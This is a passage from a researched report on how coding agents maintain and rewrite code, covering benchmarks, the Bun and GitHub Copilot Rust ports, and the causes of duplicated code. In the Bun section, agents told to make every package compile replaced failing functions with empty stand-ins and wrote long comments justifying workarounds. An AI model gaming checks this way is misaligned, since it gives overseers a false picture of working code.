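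Code debt caused some of those failures. One agent had to make parse_crontab, a scheduling package, run on Python 3. The developers had defined the missing names once for the whole file, but the agent fixed only the lines that the task exercised. Its version passed the tests for that task and the next. When later code relied on the shared definitions, eight of ten tests failed in code unrelated to the task.

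### Why the two experiments differ

The experiments found overall gaps of similar size but seem to differ on whether the gap remains when the agent's code works. In CodeThread, agents did about 5.5 points worse when building on agent code, even though that code passed every existing test. In SWE-Maintain, the disadvantage largely disappeared once the agent's code passed.

One likely reason is that two functions can pass the same tests and still behave differently. Suppose the original `normalize_card` stops with an error when a card number is missing, and an agent's version returns an empty string. If no test covers a missing number, CodeThread would accept both versions, even though a later change might depend on the error. If this explanation is right, both experiments mainly detect changed behaviour, but the tests in CodeThread missed some of the changes.

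The follow-on task in CodeThread also involves the functions that the agent has just rewritten, so it is likely to expose any difference. The tasks in SWE-Maintain are more loosely connected. Only 61% of the later tasks change a file that an earlier developer's change also touched, and 55 of the 200 have no functional connection to earlier work.

The choice of models may matter too. GPT-5 showed no overall loss in CodeThread, while GLM 4.7 lost almost 10 points. SWE-Maintain could have found a smaller effect just because it used newer models. Running both methods on the same models would show whether that explains the difference.

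Together, the results point more to changed or broken behaviour than to poor structure as the main cause. But neither experiment rules out harm from poor structure, because both use tasks that limit how much trouble it can cause.

### Design choices that neither experiment tests

CodeThread keeps the human's function names and parameters, so the human has already decided how to divide the work into functions. An agent that has to fill in `normalize_card` can't overlook that function and write a duplicate in another file. The descriptions can also specify which existing functions to call. One, from the astronomy package astropy, names a helper function and explains when to use it. Agents therefore have to do much less searching for reusable code, which they find difficult.

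SWE-Maintain lets agents make more of their own design choices, but its projects and changes are small. The median project has 1,744 lines of Python, and the developers' median change affects one file and 17 lines, not counting tests. An agent could read an entire project of this size before starting, which it can't do with a large company's codebase. Duplicated rules also have little time to diverge over three changes.

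In both experiments, an agent makes the next change, so they can't show how hard agents' code is for engineers to extend. The closest evidence comes from a controlled experiment on code that people had written with or without AI help, summarised in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026). When people later changed the code by hand, its quality score did not differ significantly between the two groups. This is mildly reassuring, but people who work with an AI assistant may catch problems that an agent working alone would leave behind.

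### SWE-CI: months of project history

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied longer sequences in *SWE-CI*. Their benchmark has 100 tasks. Each starts from an old version of a project, and the goal is to pass the tests from a later version. On average, the two versions are 233 days and 71 commits apart. The current release has 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

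Two agents share the work. An "architect" looks at the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" changes the code to meet them. The benchmark then runs the tests again, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. After each round, it calculates progress *a* as follows:

a = (tests passing now − tests passing at the start) / (tests passing in the target version − tests passing at the start)

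If fewer tests pass than at the start, the score is negative, and the benchmark divides by the number that passed at the start instead. The overall result, called EvoScore, is a weighted average over the rounds:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

A value of γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Suppose the library's code passes 40 tests at the start and the target version passes 60. If an agent's code passes 50, then 36, then 60 tests over three rounds, its progress scores are 0.5, −0.1 and 1. EvoScore rises from 0.47 with γ = 1 to 0.61 with γ = 2 because the last round scored highest.

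Chen and colleagues tested 20 models and found that newer ones scored higher than older ones from the same company. But most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had previously passed. Only two models, both Claude Opus, did so on more than half.

Small risks add up over many rounds, as they do with the business rules in Real-SWE. If a model used all 20 rounds and had an independent 7% chance of breaking something in each, it would finish only about 23% of its tasks without a regression (0.93²⁰ = 0.23). SWE-CI also forbids the programmer agent from running tests, so the library agent's digits-only edit would have stayed in the code until the next round and counted as a regression.

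There is no comparable rate for the projects' human developers, who probably broke some tests during those months too. The scores can't show that an agent's own earlier code caused its later failures, because agents tend to solve the easy requirements first and leave the hard ones for later rounds.

Chen and colleagues also compared the code in solved tasks with the developers' version. Fifteen of the 20 models followed surface conventions, such as naming and line length, better than the developers. All 20 did worse on the maintainability index, a combined score that accounts for complexity. The agents also changed fewer lines, and the researchers suggest that the developers used their extra lines to improve the structure. That may be partly true, but the developers' version also includes months of work that the tests might not cover, so some of the extra lines may serve other purposes.

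### SlopCodeBench: programs that agents write from scratch

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents more control over design than the other three benchmarks. It has 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints. An agent starts with an empty folder, writes a program, and then extends it as new requirements arrive. At each checkpoint, the agent sees its earlier code but not the earlier conversation. One problem begins with a tool for searching Python files and later adds other languages, so an agent that built the first version around Python alone has more to rewrite.

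None of the 15 models in the paper solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. When Orlanski and colleagues left out the tests from earlier checkpoints, its score rose to 28.1%. It met all the new requirements at about 55 checkpoints, but at 26 of those its program failed an older test. As in SWE-Maintain, failures on older tests account for much of the low score.

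The paper measures structure with a score called erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function has a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. If the library's login function has a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, its mass is 160. If the two other functions each have a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, each has a mass of 20, and the program's erosion is 160 / 200 = 0.8.

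Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs. In one case, the main function of a program by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The function repeated nearly identical code for each of seven options instead of using one shared function. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns, rose in 75.5% of runs.

On average, agents' code scored 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 human Python projects. The human projects' scores also rose more slowly over time. This comparison favours the human projects, because many of them are mature and had several contributors, while the agents wrote new command-line programs and were told only to meet the specification. Erosion also differed between newer models, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.49 and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.76.

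The paper's appendix reports how well several measures predict results at the next checkpoint. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure of the current code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Highest complexity of any function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
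| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion and duplication barely predict whether the agent will pass the next tests. Program length is a better predictor, especially of cost, but programs are also longest near the end of a problem, when the requirements may be hardest. Measures of structure didn't explain agents' failures in CodeThread and SWE-Maintain either.

### Whether human standards still matter

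Some engineers argue that "source code is the new assembly code", a view that John D. Cook's blog describes before giving the case against it. Few programmers read the assembly code that a compiler produces, so they don't care if it contains duplication. If agents do all the maintenance, perhaps duplication in source code will matter just as little.

In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made a clean and a messy version of each of six codebases, with both versions behaving the same way. The messy versions had more complicated functions and, in some cases, deliberately duplicated logic. They then ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 33 tasks, ten times per version. The agent's work passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on clean code and 92.1% on messy code.

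With clean code, the agent read about 7% fewer tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. A 7% saving on a task that costs a dollar is seven cents, which wouldn't pay for much of an engineer's time spent tidying. The saving varied greatly between tasks, and the agent read more on the clean version in 11 of the 27 main ones. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to measure cleanliness, so the company had little to gain from the finding that messy code didn't lower the pass rate.

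Gullstrand Heander and colleagues found a similar effect on token use. They had agents review and repair 465 pull requests written by agents, using three models, and scored the affected files from 1 to 10 with CodeHealth, a commercial measure of maintainability. The agents used 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens for each extra point. Complicated functions and conditions predicted how many tokens repairs used, but duplicated code didn't. The overall link between score and token use disappeared when the researchers adjusted for file size, so the agents may have used fewer tokens because the files were shorter.

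Structure may matter more for the correctness of refactoring. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) had language models refactor 5,000 Python files from programming competitions. The models were more likely to preserve a file's behaviour if it had a better CodeHealth score. Some of the researchers work for CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth, and competition programs are very different from large codebases. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that agents can handle any structure equally well.

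None of these studies measures how often agents change one copy of a duplicated rule but miss the other. A duplicate often exists because an agent failed to find the original. An agent that missed `normalize_card` when it fixed the login page could just as easily miss `clean_card_number` when the library adds a slash to its card numbers. Agents might still miss fewer copies than people do, because they can search a whole codebase in seconds and don't get bored. Researchers could test this by planting semantic clones in a large codebase, asking agents and engineers to change the rule, and checking every place that uses it.

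Another weakness of the comparison with assembly code is that most software has no complete description of what it should do apart from its source code. A programmer can ignore assembly because a compiler can reliably regenerate it from the source code. But if the only record that guest cards start with a letter is a line in `login.py`, an agent that rewrites the file can lose the rule without anyone noticing. The argument is more convincing for programs with very thorough tests, such as those in MirrorCode, because an agent could replace messy code and check that the new version behaves the same way.

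People also still read much of this code. Cook's blog points out that they may need to debug it or audit it for legal compliance, and reviewers at the companies that Chen and Stratton studied were already struggling to keep up. For code that only agents will read, keeping the old tests passing is the most urgent of these standards, and the evidence supports relaxing standards for style and tidiness before those for duplicated rules.

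## Large rewrites and engineers' own reports

Coding agents can now translate a program of more than half a million lines into another language in days or months, with one engineer directing most of the work. In the two best-documented cases, the agents had an old program to copy and an expert in charge. Engineers report more mixed results when agents add something new to an existing application. The faults they describe include rewritten functions, needless code and choices that don't fit the existing design.

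### How agents ported Bun

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and includes tools for building and testing JavaScript projects. Jarred Sumner originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Mistakes in releasing memory caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. The Rust compiler rejects many such mistakes, so Sumner wanted to translate Bun into Rust without changing what it does.

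*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. The agents mostly ran on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code. Sumner made the two main decisions, which were to translate everything at once and to match the Zig code as closely as possible.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a second file. Sumner read these instructions and tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

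One agent translated each file, two others reviewed the result, and another applied corrections. The reviewers saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, they caught code that compiled but freed memory that another part of the program was still using. At the peak, about 64 agents were working at once.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output for problems and changing the agents' instructions rather than fixing code by hand. The agents needed this supervision. Early on, they ran Git commands that interfered with one another's work. Later, when Sumner asked them to make every package compile, they replaced functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and within a few hours the problem stopped.

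### The regressions that passed Bun's tests

Bun's existing tests were the main check on the port. They are written in TypeScript, so they could run on both the Zig and the Rust versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests make nearly 1.4 million individual checks. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms, after confirming that the tests were really running. Sumner also read a lot of the new code alongside the original.

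By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently, as in this simplified example:

```
// Zig: add_file runs in every version of the program
assert(add_file(graph) == expected);

// Rust: the released version leaves out the whole line
debug_assert!(add_file(graph) == expected);
```

Both lines check a result and add a file to a list that Bun uses to refresh web pages during development. The released Rust version skipped the line, so refreshing broke in some React projects, though the debug version still worked.

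Another regression came from a temporary value that nobody replaced before the merge. An agent had used 64 where the Zig code had 2,048, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects hit the limit.

Nineteen regressions is about one for every 28,000 lines of Zig. That seems low for a job of this size, but there is no count from a similar port by engineers to compare it with. More may have turned up since, because Sumner was writing less than two months after the merge. By then the Rust version was already in use inside Claude Code, which Willison confirmed by finding its version number in an ordinary installation. Sumner reports that startup became 10% faster on Linux but that hardly anyone otherwise noticed the switch. The Rust version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version, though some of these fixes were made after the port.

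### GitHub's gradual rewrite

*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes the runtime's move from TypeScript to Rust. The runtime is the harness behind several GitHub products, including Copilot's command-line tool and its features in the VS Code editor. Toub, the engineer who led the move, writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

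*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the team ported one component per pull request and published 135 releases along the way. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports a total of 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. The N-API interface let the old and new parts work together during the port. Because each release changed only part of the program, the team could trace a new fault more easily than if it had replaced everything at once.

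Reviewing the code was harder. The 128 pull requests contained more than 800,000 lines, an average of over 6,000 each, and Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that no human read all the lines. GitHub publicly credited "just one engineer and a team of agents", which Jovanović considers true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages.

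The table compares the two projects.

| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust |
| Size | about 535,000 lines of Zig | more than 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days | about 14.5 weeks |
| Method | everything at once | one component at a time |
| AI cost | about $165,000 | about $120,000 |
| Engineer's estimate without agents | three engineers for a year | a whole team for one to two years |

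The AI costs don't include anyone's salary. Toub counts about three weeks of personal time on top of the $120,000, and the colleagues' time would add to that. Sumner's figure also leaves out the agents' work after the merge, which included fixing regressions and 11 rounds of security review.

Estimates of how long a rewrite would take without agents are rough. The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI* explains that engineers usually make them for projects they don't want to do, when the exact figure hardly matters. It also reports that in 2021, about ten engineers at the software company Sentry took a year and a half to convert 95,000 lines of JavaScript to TypeScript, at an estimated cost of $2–4 million. At $300,000 a year per engineer, that is 7 to 13 years of one engineer's work, or roughly 7,000 to 14,000 lines per engineer a year. Sumner's estimate assumes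 about 178,000. The two jobs were different, but the gap suggests that Sumner may have underestimated how long people would need.

### Why rewrites suit agents

Agents are well suited to ports partly because the old program serves as the specification, as in MirrorCode. In *What's in a codebase?*, Brian Lee calls the codebase the most faithful specification of a product, because it is what users and engineers deal with every day.

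The design is largely settled too. An agent that translates `normalize_card` doesn't have to decide which file should hold the rule, or whether the login and registration pages should share it. Engineer's Codex contrasts this with new software, where even deciding whether a part should exist may take trial and error.

The work also divides easily into small pieces with clear feedback. At one point, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors in Bun's new code. That many would overwhelm one person, but the agents could divide them by package and keep fixing them until the code compiled.

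An old program helps agents less if they overlook some of what it does, and Engineer's Codex warns that they miss its hidden behaviour. A line-by-line port reduces this risk because it should carry over even the rules that no test covers.

Hidden behaviour is a reason to be careful about applying the Bun result to older systems. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, software engineering professor Arie van Deursen discusses a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of one engineer porting a million lines in one month. He calls it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers could modernise a codebase of several million lines within months.

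Bun's port shows that the speed is possible, since 535,000 lines in 11 days is a rate of nearly 1.5 million a month. But Bun had more than a million automated checks, and its original author was in charge. Many of the old government and finance systems that van Deursen worries about probably have neither.

### Copied and improved architecture

Sumner deliberately kept Bun's architecture, describing the result in the pull request (reposted by bubbles.town) as having "the same architecture, the same data structures". This was sensible because the team could find its way around the new code immediately, but it makes the port weak evidence that agents can design a large program. An agent that ported the library's website the same way would translate both `normalize_card` and `clean_card_number`, and new members still couldn't log in.

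The main structural change split Bun into about 100 packages to make it compile faster. Parts of the Zig code had circular dependencies, which Rust doesn't allow between packages, so agents had to work out where that code should go. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, which follows the port through its commits, describes a 175-line program that an agent wrote to map 96 packages and their intended order. This was design work, but Sumner had set the goal and the compiler could check the result.

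Agents also worked on removing duplicated code around the time of the merge, and Sumner expects more restructuring after the first Rust release. In July, about 4% of the Rust code was in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't fully check how the program uses memory. Some of these blocks will remain because Bun relies on C and C++ libraries.

GitHub's rewrite did make one important architectural improvement. Programs in six languages can now embed the Copilot runtime without a separate JavaScript engine, although this was still optional in October. In GitHub's tests, the new runtime was 6 to 21 times faster when embedded. But the human team chose this goal, so the improvement isn't evidence that agents would have thought of it.

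Experienced engineers disagree about the Bun port. Willison (2026) calls it "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", though the praise is mainly for Sumner's process. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, is more critical, recalling in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that Sumner used to take on problems too early and get mediocre engineering results. If that fairly describes Bun's original design, a faithful port has kept its weaknesses. Kelley isn't neutral, though, because Bun was a prominent Zig project until Sumner moved it to Rust.

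### Published successes and unpublished failures

The two ports show that agents can do work of this kind, but they don't show how often agents succeed. Companies have little reason to write about a rewrite they abandoned. Suppose 20 companies try one and five succeed. If four of the successful companies and one of the 15 failures publish accounts, readers will see an 80% success rate when the true rate is 25%.

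Sumner and Toub also have a commercial interest in the tools they describe. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner. GitHub sells Copilot, which Toub's team used for the rewrite. Readers can still easily check some of Sumner's account because Bun's code and tests are public, but the estimates of time saved depend on the engineers' judgement.

Sumner and Toub are also not average engineers. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun alone in a year, and Toub holds one of Microsoft's most senior engineering titles. A less experienced engineer with the same agents might not have noticed the empty stand-ins or known how to change the process. The ports therefore show what agents can do under expert direction, not whether they can replace a typical engineer.

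### Adding GitLab to an existing application

*Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) describes a smaller case that reveals more about design. Doernenburg used an agent to add GitLab support to CCMenu, a Mac application that shows the status of software builds and already worked with GitHub, a similar service. Doernenburg tried this with Claude Sonnet 3.5 in a tool called Windsurf in summer 2025, and later with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code.

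The agent could use three existing GitHub files as a model. It got much of the translation right, including differences in names and data formats between the two services. But its new functions wrongly required an access token every time, though users need one only for private projects. CCMenu's GitHub code marks the token as optional wherever a request can work without one.

The new functions compiled, so the mistake stayed hidden until the next step, when the agent wrote a page that might not have a token. The compiler reported an error, and Doernenburg pasted the message into Windsurf. The agent's fix was to pass an empty string whenever there was no token:

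```swift
// The agent's version
func requestForGroupProjects(group: String, token: String)
requestForGroupProjects(group: name, token: apiToken ?? "")

// Doernenburg's version
func requestForGroupProjects(group: String, token: String?)
requestForGroupProjects(group: name, token: apiToken)
```

The agent's version works, but it uses an empty string to mean "no token", unlike the rest of the program. All code that calls the function also needs the same workaround. Doernenburg's version adds a single question mark to the function, which tells Swift that the token is optional.

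Doernenburg noticed other faults while supervising the work:

- The agent wanted to add an unnecessary cache (a store of earlier results) and couldn't explain why.
- It wrote complicated code to handle an overlap between users and organisations that exists in GitHub but not in GitLab.
- It rebuilt web addresses in several places instead of calling existing functions, and often left out features such as an option to use a different address for testing.

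The repeated address code resembles the library's duplicate function, but the copies were incomplete from the start. The code did what users needed, so tests of the new feature would probably have passed. Both agents also wrongly assumed that GitLab's build data included a link to each user's picture, and Doernenburg eventually wrote that part by hand.

Sonnet 4.5 needed less correction than Sonnet 3.5, and Doernenburg now uses Claude Code regularly. Doernenburg calls the exercise an anecdote, and both models are now old, so we can't tell from it how often current agents make these mistakes. It does show why an example helps less than a specification. The agent had to work out which parts of the GitHub code to copy, call or leave out, a choice that rarely arises in a direct port.

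### Epoch's trial and other reports from 2026

Epoch AI's November trial, in which none of six models met the standard for its employees, is of little use for judging software engineering. The trial grew out of a project that *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes as testing regular work such as graphic design and research planning. Epoch AI gives drafting short research articles as another example, from the 11 tasks in the October round, and none of these three examples is a software task.

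An earlier Epoch trial, in February, did include an original to copy. The researcher Anson Ho asked Claude Code to recreate GATE, an interactive economic model on Epoch's website with more than 40 parameters. According to gu-log's *An Epoch AI Researcher Tested It* (2026), the resulting website was beautiful but its maths was broken. Having an original to copy therefore doesn't guarantee success. A web page can look finished while its numbers are wrong, whereas Bun's tests would have exposed many wrong results automatically.

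More favourable reports followed later in the year. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens testing GPT-6 Astra on practical tasks before the model's September launch. It concluded that Astra belonged to a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". The trial covered far more work than Doernenburg's test, but the conclusion is a general impression from people with early access, not a count of successes or a review of the code's design.

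Engineer's Codex suggests that reusing code may matter less now that agents have made code easier to write. Shopify, for example, is replacing its shared mobile code with separate versions for iPhone and Android. Discord is also replacing its mobile framework, but it plans to share the application's logic between platforms. The argument is stronger for writing a second version than for keeping the two consistent. If the library had two mobile apps, an engineer would have to add the new slash rule to both, but would at least know that both existed, which wasn't the case with `clean_card_number`.

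The most useful team report may be Microsoft's account of using Copilot's agent on its .NET software for ten months, because it counts failures. According to daily.dev's summary, the agent's success rate was 67.9% overall, 84.7% for clean-up and removal tasks, and 54.5% for performance work. The agent did well on narrow, mechanical tasks but struggled with architectural judgement. Better setup instructions raised its success rate from 41.7% to about 71%, so poor preparation caused some of the early failures.

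Nearly two-thirds of the lines the .NET agent added were tests, but according to the summary, such tests can require incorrect behaviour. In the library's codebase, an agent that mistook the G in guest card numbers for a typo might write a test that requires the login page to remove the G. That test would pass only while guests were locked out, so an engineer who fixed the login page would appear to have broken it.

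## Why agents duplicate code and miss conventions, and what could change it

Agents sometimes duplicate code because they never find the original, but in one experiment they also failed to reuse functions they had just read. They miss some conventions because nobody has written them down. Two other plausible explanations are untested. Training may reward only passing tests, and agents don't have to deal with the problems their code causes later. Researchers have tested several remedies, including better search, instruction files and a second pass over the code. Most help with some faults, but they often cost more to run, and a few make the code less likely to work.

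### Searching for a function with an unexpected name

Coding agents often look for code with grep, a tool that lists every line containing a given piece of text. This works badly when a function's name doesn't describe its purpose. Suppose the library's rule for tidying card numbers had a vaguer name and sat in a different file:

```python
# text_tools.py, already in the codebase
def squash(value):
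    result = ""
    for ch in value:
        if ch not in " -":
            result += ch
    return result
```

An agent that searches for "normalize", "clean" or "hyphen" won't find this function, because none of those words appears in it. A search for "card" might return the line `member.card = squash(text)` from the registration page, but the agent would still have to look up `squash` to learn what it does. If it doesn't, it will probably write its own `clean_card_number`.

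Semantic search is meant to solve this by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that Huang and colleagues used to find similar functions. A query such as "remove spaces and hyphens from a card number" can match the function `squash` without containing its name.

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings vs. Grep*, compared the two kinds of search on 1,265 descriptions of real changes to ten Python projects. Each method ranked a project's files, and the score depended on how near the top it put the files that the developers had changed. When there is one right file, the score is:

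score = 1 / log₂(rank + 1)

A file in first place scores 1, one in third place scores 0.5, and one below tenth place scores zero. For text search, the researchers used BM25, which ranks files by the words they share with the description and gives rare words more weight. They also tried adding a language model's guesses at names and error messages in the code to the text search.

| Source of the descriptions | Semantic search | Text search | Text search with guessed names |
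|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified issues | 0.532 | 0.498 | 0.613 |
| Pull requests from 2022 | 0.572 | 0.447 | 0.635 |
| Pull requests from 2023 | 0.544 | 0.455 | 0.603 |
| Pull requests from 2026 | 0.597 | 0.539 | 0.651 |

Semantic search did better than plain text search, but text search with guessed names did better than semantic search in all four groups, though the difference was statistically significant only on the SWE-bench issues.

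A pull request to the data-analysis package pandas shows how wording affects search. Its title mentioned the documentation twice, so text search ranked a documentation settings file first and the right file eighth. Semantic search ranked the right file first. After a language model rewrote the description in terms of what the code did, text search ranked the right file first, but semantic search ranked it seventh.

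The results also support the idea that text search depends on names. Xue and colleagues sorted the descriptions by the rarest word each shared with the right file. Semantic search led by 0.125 in the quarter where that word was most common, while text search led by 0.046 in the quarter where it was rarest. The pattern is weak for individual descriptions, and a planned test on 29 other projects pointed the same way but was inconclusive.

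Better search tools make less difference to a whole agent. Xue and colleagues tested an agent on 96 tasks with different search tools, and the share of tasks in which it edited exactly the right files varied by only about four percentage points. On 30 of those tasks, the share ranged from 3% to 30% depending on the model. An agent can try several search terms and follow calls from one file to another, which makes up for some of grep's weakness.

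Other experiments found larger benefits in narrower settings. In Aktas's *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026), agents using semantic search correctly answered 65.2% of questions about codebases, compared with 46.2% when a second agent did the searching and reported back. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026), small models found the right files more accurately with semantic search than with grep, although one grep-based model was better at finding the right functions. In *CodeGrep* (2026), a specially trained search model raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified by only 1.2 percentage points, or six tasks out of 500, but cut the tokens used on solved tasks by 19%.

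None of these results measures reuse directly. In Xue's experiment, the right files were the ones developers edited, but a useful helper function often sits in a file that the change doesn't touch. A tool could lead an agent straight to `login.py` without helping it find `squash`.

### Functions that agents read but don't use

Ma and colleagues recorded what agents read in RepoReuse, their benchmark of five consecutive requests. On the first request, agents read at least one line of 83.6% of the existing project functions that the reference solution used, but by the fifth they read only 35.4%. The share of these functions that they called fell only from an average of 64.5% to 61.2%, so the drop in reading explains little of the duplication that built up over the five requests. Ma and colleagues think the agents may have learned from their own earlier code how to call the functions.

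The agents also had chances to reuse functions they had written themselves. The requests listed these functions and encouraged agents to reuse them. The agents read at least 98.9% of the functions but called only 67.0% to 86.4%, depending on the model and harness. Reading one line counted as reading a function, so the agents may not have understood every function they read, but poor search can't explain why they didn't call functions they had already opened.

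In another test, Ma and colleagues varied the information Qwen3.7-plus received about its earlier work. The code stayed in the project in all three versions.

| What the request included | Own functions reused, % | Chains with a rewritten function by the fifth request, % | Tests passed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about earlier work | 30.0 | 89.3 | 72.4 |
| A list of functions and what they do | 67.8 | 69.3 | 71.9 |
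| The full source code | 29.2 | 94.7 | 70.2 |

Giving the agent a short list of functions more than doubled reuse, while giving it the full source code didn't help. However, only the version with the list told the agent to reuse the functions, so the instruction may have mattered more than the list. With the list, the agent also opened about half as many files and reused fewer of the project's original functions (50.5% instead of 58.9%).

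A list like this would be hard to extend to a large codebase. With 20,000 functions and 30 tokens per entry, it would take 600,000 tokens, which would fill much or all of a model's context window. The harness would have to choose which entries to show, which is again a search problem.

Company data also suggest that agents write new code when they could call a well-known library. LeadDev's *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026) describes a study of 3.52 million changes at a large technology company. AI-written C++ made 30% to 40% fewer calls to standard libraries and other shared interfaces, and contained nearly twice as many loops. The C++ standard library appears many times in models' training data, so agents shouldn't need to search for it. However, some of the missing calls may have been to the company's own code, which would not be in that data.

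This shows that agents duplicate some code because they fail to find the existing version, but that isn't the only cause. They also seem inclined to write new code, possibly because of how companies train them.

### Rewards that treat reuse and duplication alike

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the attempts that score above average more likely in future. According to *CodeScaler* (2026), most existing systems for training models on code give a simple pass-or-fail reward from running the code:

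R = 1 if the tests pass, 0 if they fail

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the library's login fix. Two call `normalize_card` and two write `clean_card_number`, and all four pass. Every attempt scores 1, which is also the average, so training favours neither approach.

The reward could even favour duplication. To reuse a function, the model has to search for it and may misunderstand what it finds. If attempts that reuse code pass 85% of the time and attempts that duplicate it pass 90% of the time, duplication receives a higher average reward.

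A penalty would change this:

R = T − λD

T is the test result, D is 1 if the attempt duplicates existing code and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 0.2, the two working duplicates score 0.8 and the two working reuses score 1. Reuse now scores above the average of 0.9, so training favours it. In the example with different pass rates, duplication would earn 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 on average, compared with 0.85 for reuse. Any penalty above 0.05 would be enough to favour reuse in that example. The penalty should also stay below 1, so that a working duplicate still scores more than a change that breaks the login page.

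The arithmetic shows that a reward based only on tests can't train a model to prefer reuse when both versions pass, but such rewards may not have caused the duplication that researchers have measured. Companies may already use other rewards for their leading models, and a model could also have learned to duplicate code from the human code in its training data. The explanation remains conjecture until someone trains two copies of one model, one with the penalty and one without, and compares how often they reuse code.

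Companies also train models on people's preferences between answers, and Huang and colleagues suggest this may favour code that looks correct and helpful over code that fits the project. A person comparing two versions of the login fix might well prefer `clean_card_number` because it is short and clear, especially if they can't see `registration.py`. This is also conjecture, offered as a possible reason why reviewers didn't react badly to redundant code. Huang and colleagues didn't compare models trained with and without human preferences.

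### Training on quality as well as tests

Researchers have started to add code quality to the reinforcement learning reward. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) uses a weighted sum of four parts, one of which comes from Ruff, a linter (a program that looks for faults in code without running it). *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes a similar reward for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the 0-to-10 score that another linter, Pylint, gives each piece of code.

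Linters are consistent and take little compute, and they can discourage unused variables or unreachable code. But `clean_card_number` has no such faults, so discouraging it requires a reward based on how the new code compares with the rest of the project.

A rubric can do that. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a language model writes a separate rubric for each issue. Each criterion has a rule in plain words, a description of the code it applies to, and a weight. The rubric for the login fix could give 30% of the marks for calling `normalize_card` and 10% for leaving other pages unchanged.

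Having experts write rubrics for this many tasks would be expensive. At FrontierCode's rate of more than 40 hours per task, 1,000 tasks would take one person about 20 years. Rubrics written by a language model are much cheaper, but the model needs information about `normalize_card`. The original developer's fix could provide that if it called the function. If the developer had also missed the function, the rubric might reward the duplicate.

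### Rules that nobody has written down

Search and training can't help with a rule that appears nowhere in the codebase. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a senior engineer who keeps making the same correction to agents' code. The agents catch every kind of error and log it, but the project's convention is to turn each low-level error into a specific type that the rest of the program understands.

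In the library's codebase, the difference might look like this:

```python
# What the agent writes
except Exception as e:
    log(e)

# What the project expects
except DatabaseTimeout:
    raise CatalogueUnavailable()
```

Both versions stop the page from crashing when the database is slow. But the agent's version doesn't signal to the rest of the program that the catalogue is unavailable, so the program can't show members a helpful message.

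An agent might work out this rule from similar code, but some rules are spread across too much of the code for that. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes agreements between several parts of a program that no single file explains. In one case, an agent confidently submitted a well-organised solution that failed every test. It had no sign that it was missing anything, so it had no reason to search further or ask.

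Plans are even harder to infer than conventions. If the library is going to replace its card system in the spring, a small temporary fix may be better than a shared function. An agent can't make that choice unless the people who know about the plan write it down or the agent asks them.

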